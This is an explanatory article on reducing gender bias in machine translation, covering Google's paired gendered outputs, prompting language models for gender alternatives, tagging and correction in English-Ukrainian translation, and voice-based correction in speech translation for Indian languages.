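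The replacement method starts from a single translation. If the source is gender-neutral but the translation is gendered, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender, and a final step checks that nothing else has changed. Google trained the rewriter on millions of English examples made by swapping pronouns. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", Google used a language model to choose the version that fitted the sentence. In April 2020, Google used this method for translations from Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish into English. It also added English to Spanish, its most popular language pair, using the earlier approach.

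Johnson counts a translation as biased if it chooses a gender that the source left open. By this measure, the new method removed at least 90% of the bias for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% to 95%. When the system decided to show a pair, it was right 97% of the time.

Longer texts are the main weakness. In February 2025, Google still translated Savoldi and colleagues' Finnish example about a doctor and a nurse with stereotyped genders, almost five years after it added Finnish. Johnson wrote in 2020 that Google planned to extend the work to whole documents, but the help page mentions only words, phrases and sentences.

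Documents are hard partly because each ambiguous person doubles the number of versions, a problem that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also raise. The Greek example with six people in a bar has 64 possible versions, and a staff list of 20 has more than a million. Putting a switch beside each name would take only 20 switches for the staff list, but the system would have to work out which articles, adjectives and pronouns belong to which person.

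Microsoft also offers masculine and feminine alternatives for translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian, which it announced in *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023). An example in its *Bing Search* guidelines translates "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue" into Spanish with both "nuestra abogada" and "nuestro abogado".

Paired outputs reduce stereotyping for the person using the translator, and they save a woman some editing because she can copy the feminine version. They don't help non-binary people. They also do little for people who read a page someone else translated, because they see only the version that person kept.

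Google may be moving towards asking users about gender. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Google Translate wants to give you more control with alternative translations* described an unreleased button for alternative translations. PhoneArena's *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward* predicted that it would let users choose whether they were speaking to a man or a woman. Google launched AI-generated alternatives that February, and *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) presents them as especially useful for idioms. Letting users specify the listener's gender would help with a sentence like "you are tired", but not with sentences about the nurse or the engineer.

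### Asking a language model for every gender

Language models can list alternatives for any language they can translate into, without a separate system for each language pair. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tested this with English sentences such as "The assistant finished the work", covering 30 occupations: ten mostly female, ten mostly male and ten mixed. When asked only for a translation into Greek, German or Spanish, GPT-4o used the masculine in about 77% of sentences, slightly more often than Google Translate (71%) or DeepL (70%).

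They then asked for "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender" for the 30 basic sentences. GPT-4o gave the following alternatives, and most of the rest were errors.

| Target language | Alternatives per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Both in one sentence | Neutral or inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 0% | 1–2% |
| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 6% | 17% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 3% | 8% |
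| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 1% | 54% |

A model that lists one masculine and one feminine form will always produce near-equal shares of each. GPT-4o's near-equal shares therefore mean that it mostly followed the instruction, not that its default had changed.

The alternatives also followed no consistent strategy, and some differed only in how they translated "finished the work". Output from EuroLLM, a much smaller model, included praise for the user for considering gender, but its answers were mostly missing, incomplete or in English. Hackenbuchner and colleagues note that explicit prompting made the results worse in an earlier study by Vanmassenhove. Their own success was on 30 short sentences, with a model that newer ones have since replaced.

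Prompting mainly reduces under-representation, and it could help non-binary people in German or Dutch but did almost nothing for them in Greek. Without the special prompt, systems often failed to produce neutral wording even when the English used a neutral pronoun. For sentences like "The assistant finished their work", no system produced neutral wording more than 7% of the time in Greek, German or Spanish. In Dutch, "their" made the translations less neutral, because systems that had written a neutral sentence without it often wrote "his work" with it. Google Translate and DeepL sometimes treated "their" as plural, turning one firefighter into several in German.

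Checking neutral output automatically is also difficult. GPT-4o labelled most of the neutral Dutch translations as masculine, and its agreement with the human labels averaged 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer who relied on it could wrongly reject neutral translations as biased.

### Tags and corrections in Ukrainian

When someone already knows the person's gender, the system only has to use it. Ivanovs and colleagues compared two ways of supplying it for translation from English into Ukrainian. The first, tagging, puts a label such as "female" in front of the English sentence. They trained OPUS-MT and mBART further on 1,287 tagged sentences. For the second, they kept the original systems unchanged and used Lapa, a Ukrainian language model, to edit the translations so that the word for the occupation had the required gender.

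The study tested 81 occupations in ten sentence patterns, and two Ukrainian speakers labelled the results. The table shows how often the translation had the right gender in three of the patterns.

| Sentence | System | Untreated | Tagged | Corrected by Lapa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anne is a..." | mBART | 42.0% | 8.6% | 82.7% |
| "Anne is a..." | OPUS-MT | 13.6% | 19.8% | 79.0% |
| "Anne is an experienced..." | mBART | 58.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
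| "Anne is an experienced..." | OPUS-MT | 37.0% | 4.9% | 58.0% |
| "Tom is a..." | mBART | 91.4% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| "Tom is a..." | OPUS-MT | 91.4% | 95.1% | 93.8% |

Tagging mostly backfired, and the feminine share of the output fell from 15.4% to 5.4%. Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the tags conflicted with what the systems had learned before and that the training set was too small. The tags may also have been wrong, because a script assigned them by looking for words such as "mother" and "she". If it didn't recognise "Anne", it would have labelled sentences about her neutral. This is only a possibility, since the paper's diagram shows a sentence about an Anna with a female tag. Earlier studies got better results from tags, including for Latvian and Lithuanian, so this failure isn't strong evidence against tagging in general.

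Lapa's corrections worked much better, but the overall scores depend heavily on the policy for ambiguous sentences. Six of the ten patterns gave no gender, and Ivanovs and colleagues counted the masculine as correct for these because it is the Ukrainian default. A program that always wrote the masculine would therefore score 80%. Before correction, mBART scored 81.8% and OPUS-MT 76.4%. After correction, they scored 86.9% and 84.6%. Anyone who rejects the masculine default would have to score most of the test differently.

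The feminine share after correction was 22.9%, close to the 20% of source sentences about Anne. The match is partly a coincidence, because the accuracy figures imply that only about 15 of those 22.9 points came from her sentences. The rest were feminine forms for other people, mostly ones whose gender was not stated.

Correction reduces misgendering and would spare a woman some editing, but it is less reliable for jobs associated with men. For women in those jobs, the corrected translations were right 62.9% of the time with mBART and 52.9% with OPUS-MT. Sometimes correction made the adjective feminine but not the job title. According to Ivanovs and colleagues, Nunziatini and Diego found that GPT-4 fixed 80% of the gender problems in their Spanish translations but also made unnecessary edits. Correction also can't determine the unnamed engineer's gender, so somebody still has to tell the model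 which gender to use.

### Using the speaker's voice

A speech translation system can guess a speaker's gender from their voice. In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced a tool that does this, called Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation (HGAST). It corrects translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. In Hindi, a man says "gaya" for "went" and a woman says "gayi", but existing systems often use the masculine verb for women.

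HGAST edits the output of an existing system, so that system doesn't need retraining. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps. The tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice, then finds the verb form that should match it. A language model substitutes the right form under tight restrictions, and a last check confirms that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged. For female speakers, accuracy was as high as 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi, according to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026). Those are the best results, and a fair assessment also depends on how often the tool changes a man's correct verb.

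Other researchers build the same ability into the translation system. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) attributes these systems' masculine bias largely to machine-translated training data. It proposes using a language model to correct those translations to match each speaker's gender, then training the system on the corrected data so that it learns to use the voice as a cue. Without such training, newer designs may be worse than older ones. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025), Fucci, Gaido and colleagues found that newer designs retain less information about the speaker's gender and use the masculine more. Even the older design they tested sometimes used both feminine and masculine words for a woman in the same sentence.

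Voice-based correction reduces the misgendering of women whose voices the software classifies as female. It doesn't help the nurse and the engineer when someone else is talking about them, because their voices aren't in the recording. It can also misgender people in new ways, a risk that *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* raises alongside the masculine default. A trans woman with a low voice may get masculine verbs with or without the tool. A trans man with a high voice could be worse off, because the correction would replace the masculine forms that were right for him with feminine ones. Non-binary speakers are given masculine or feminine forms with or without the correction.

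A setting that lets speakers choose their own gendered forms would avoid these mistakes. The software would need to ask only once, and it could use the speaker's voice to choose forms only for people who leave the setting blank or agree to that use.
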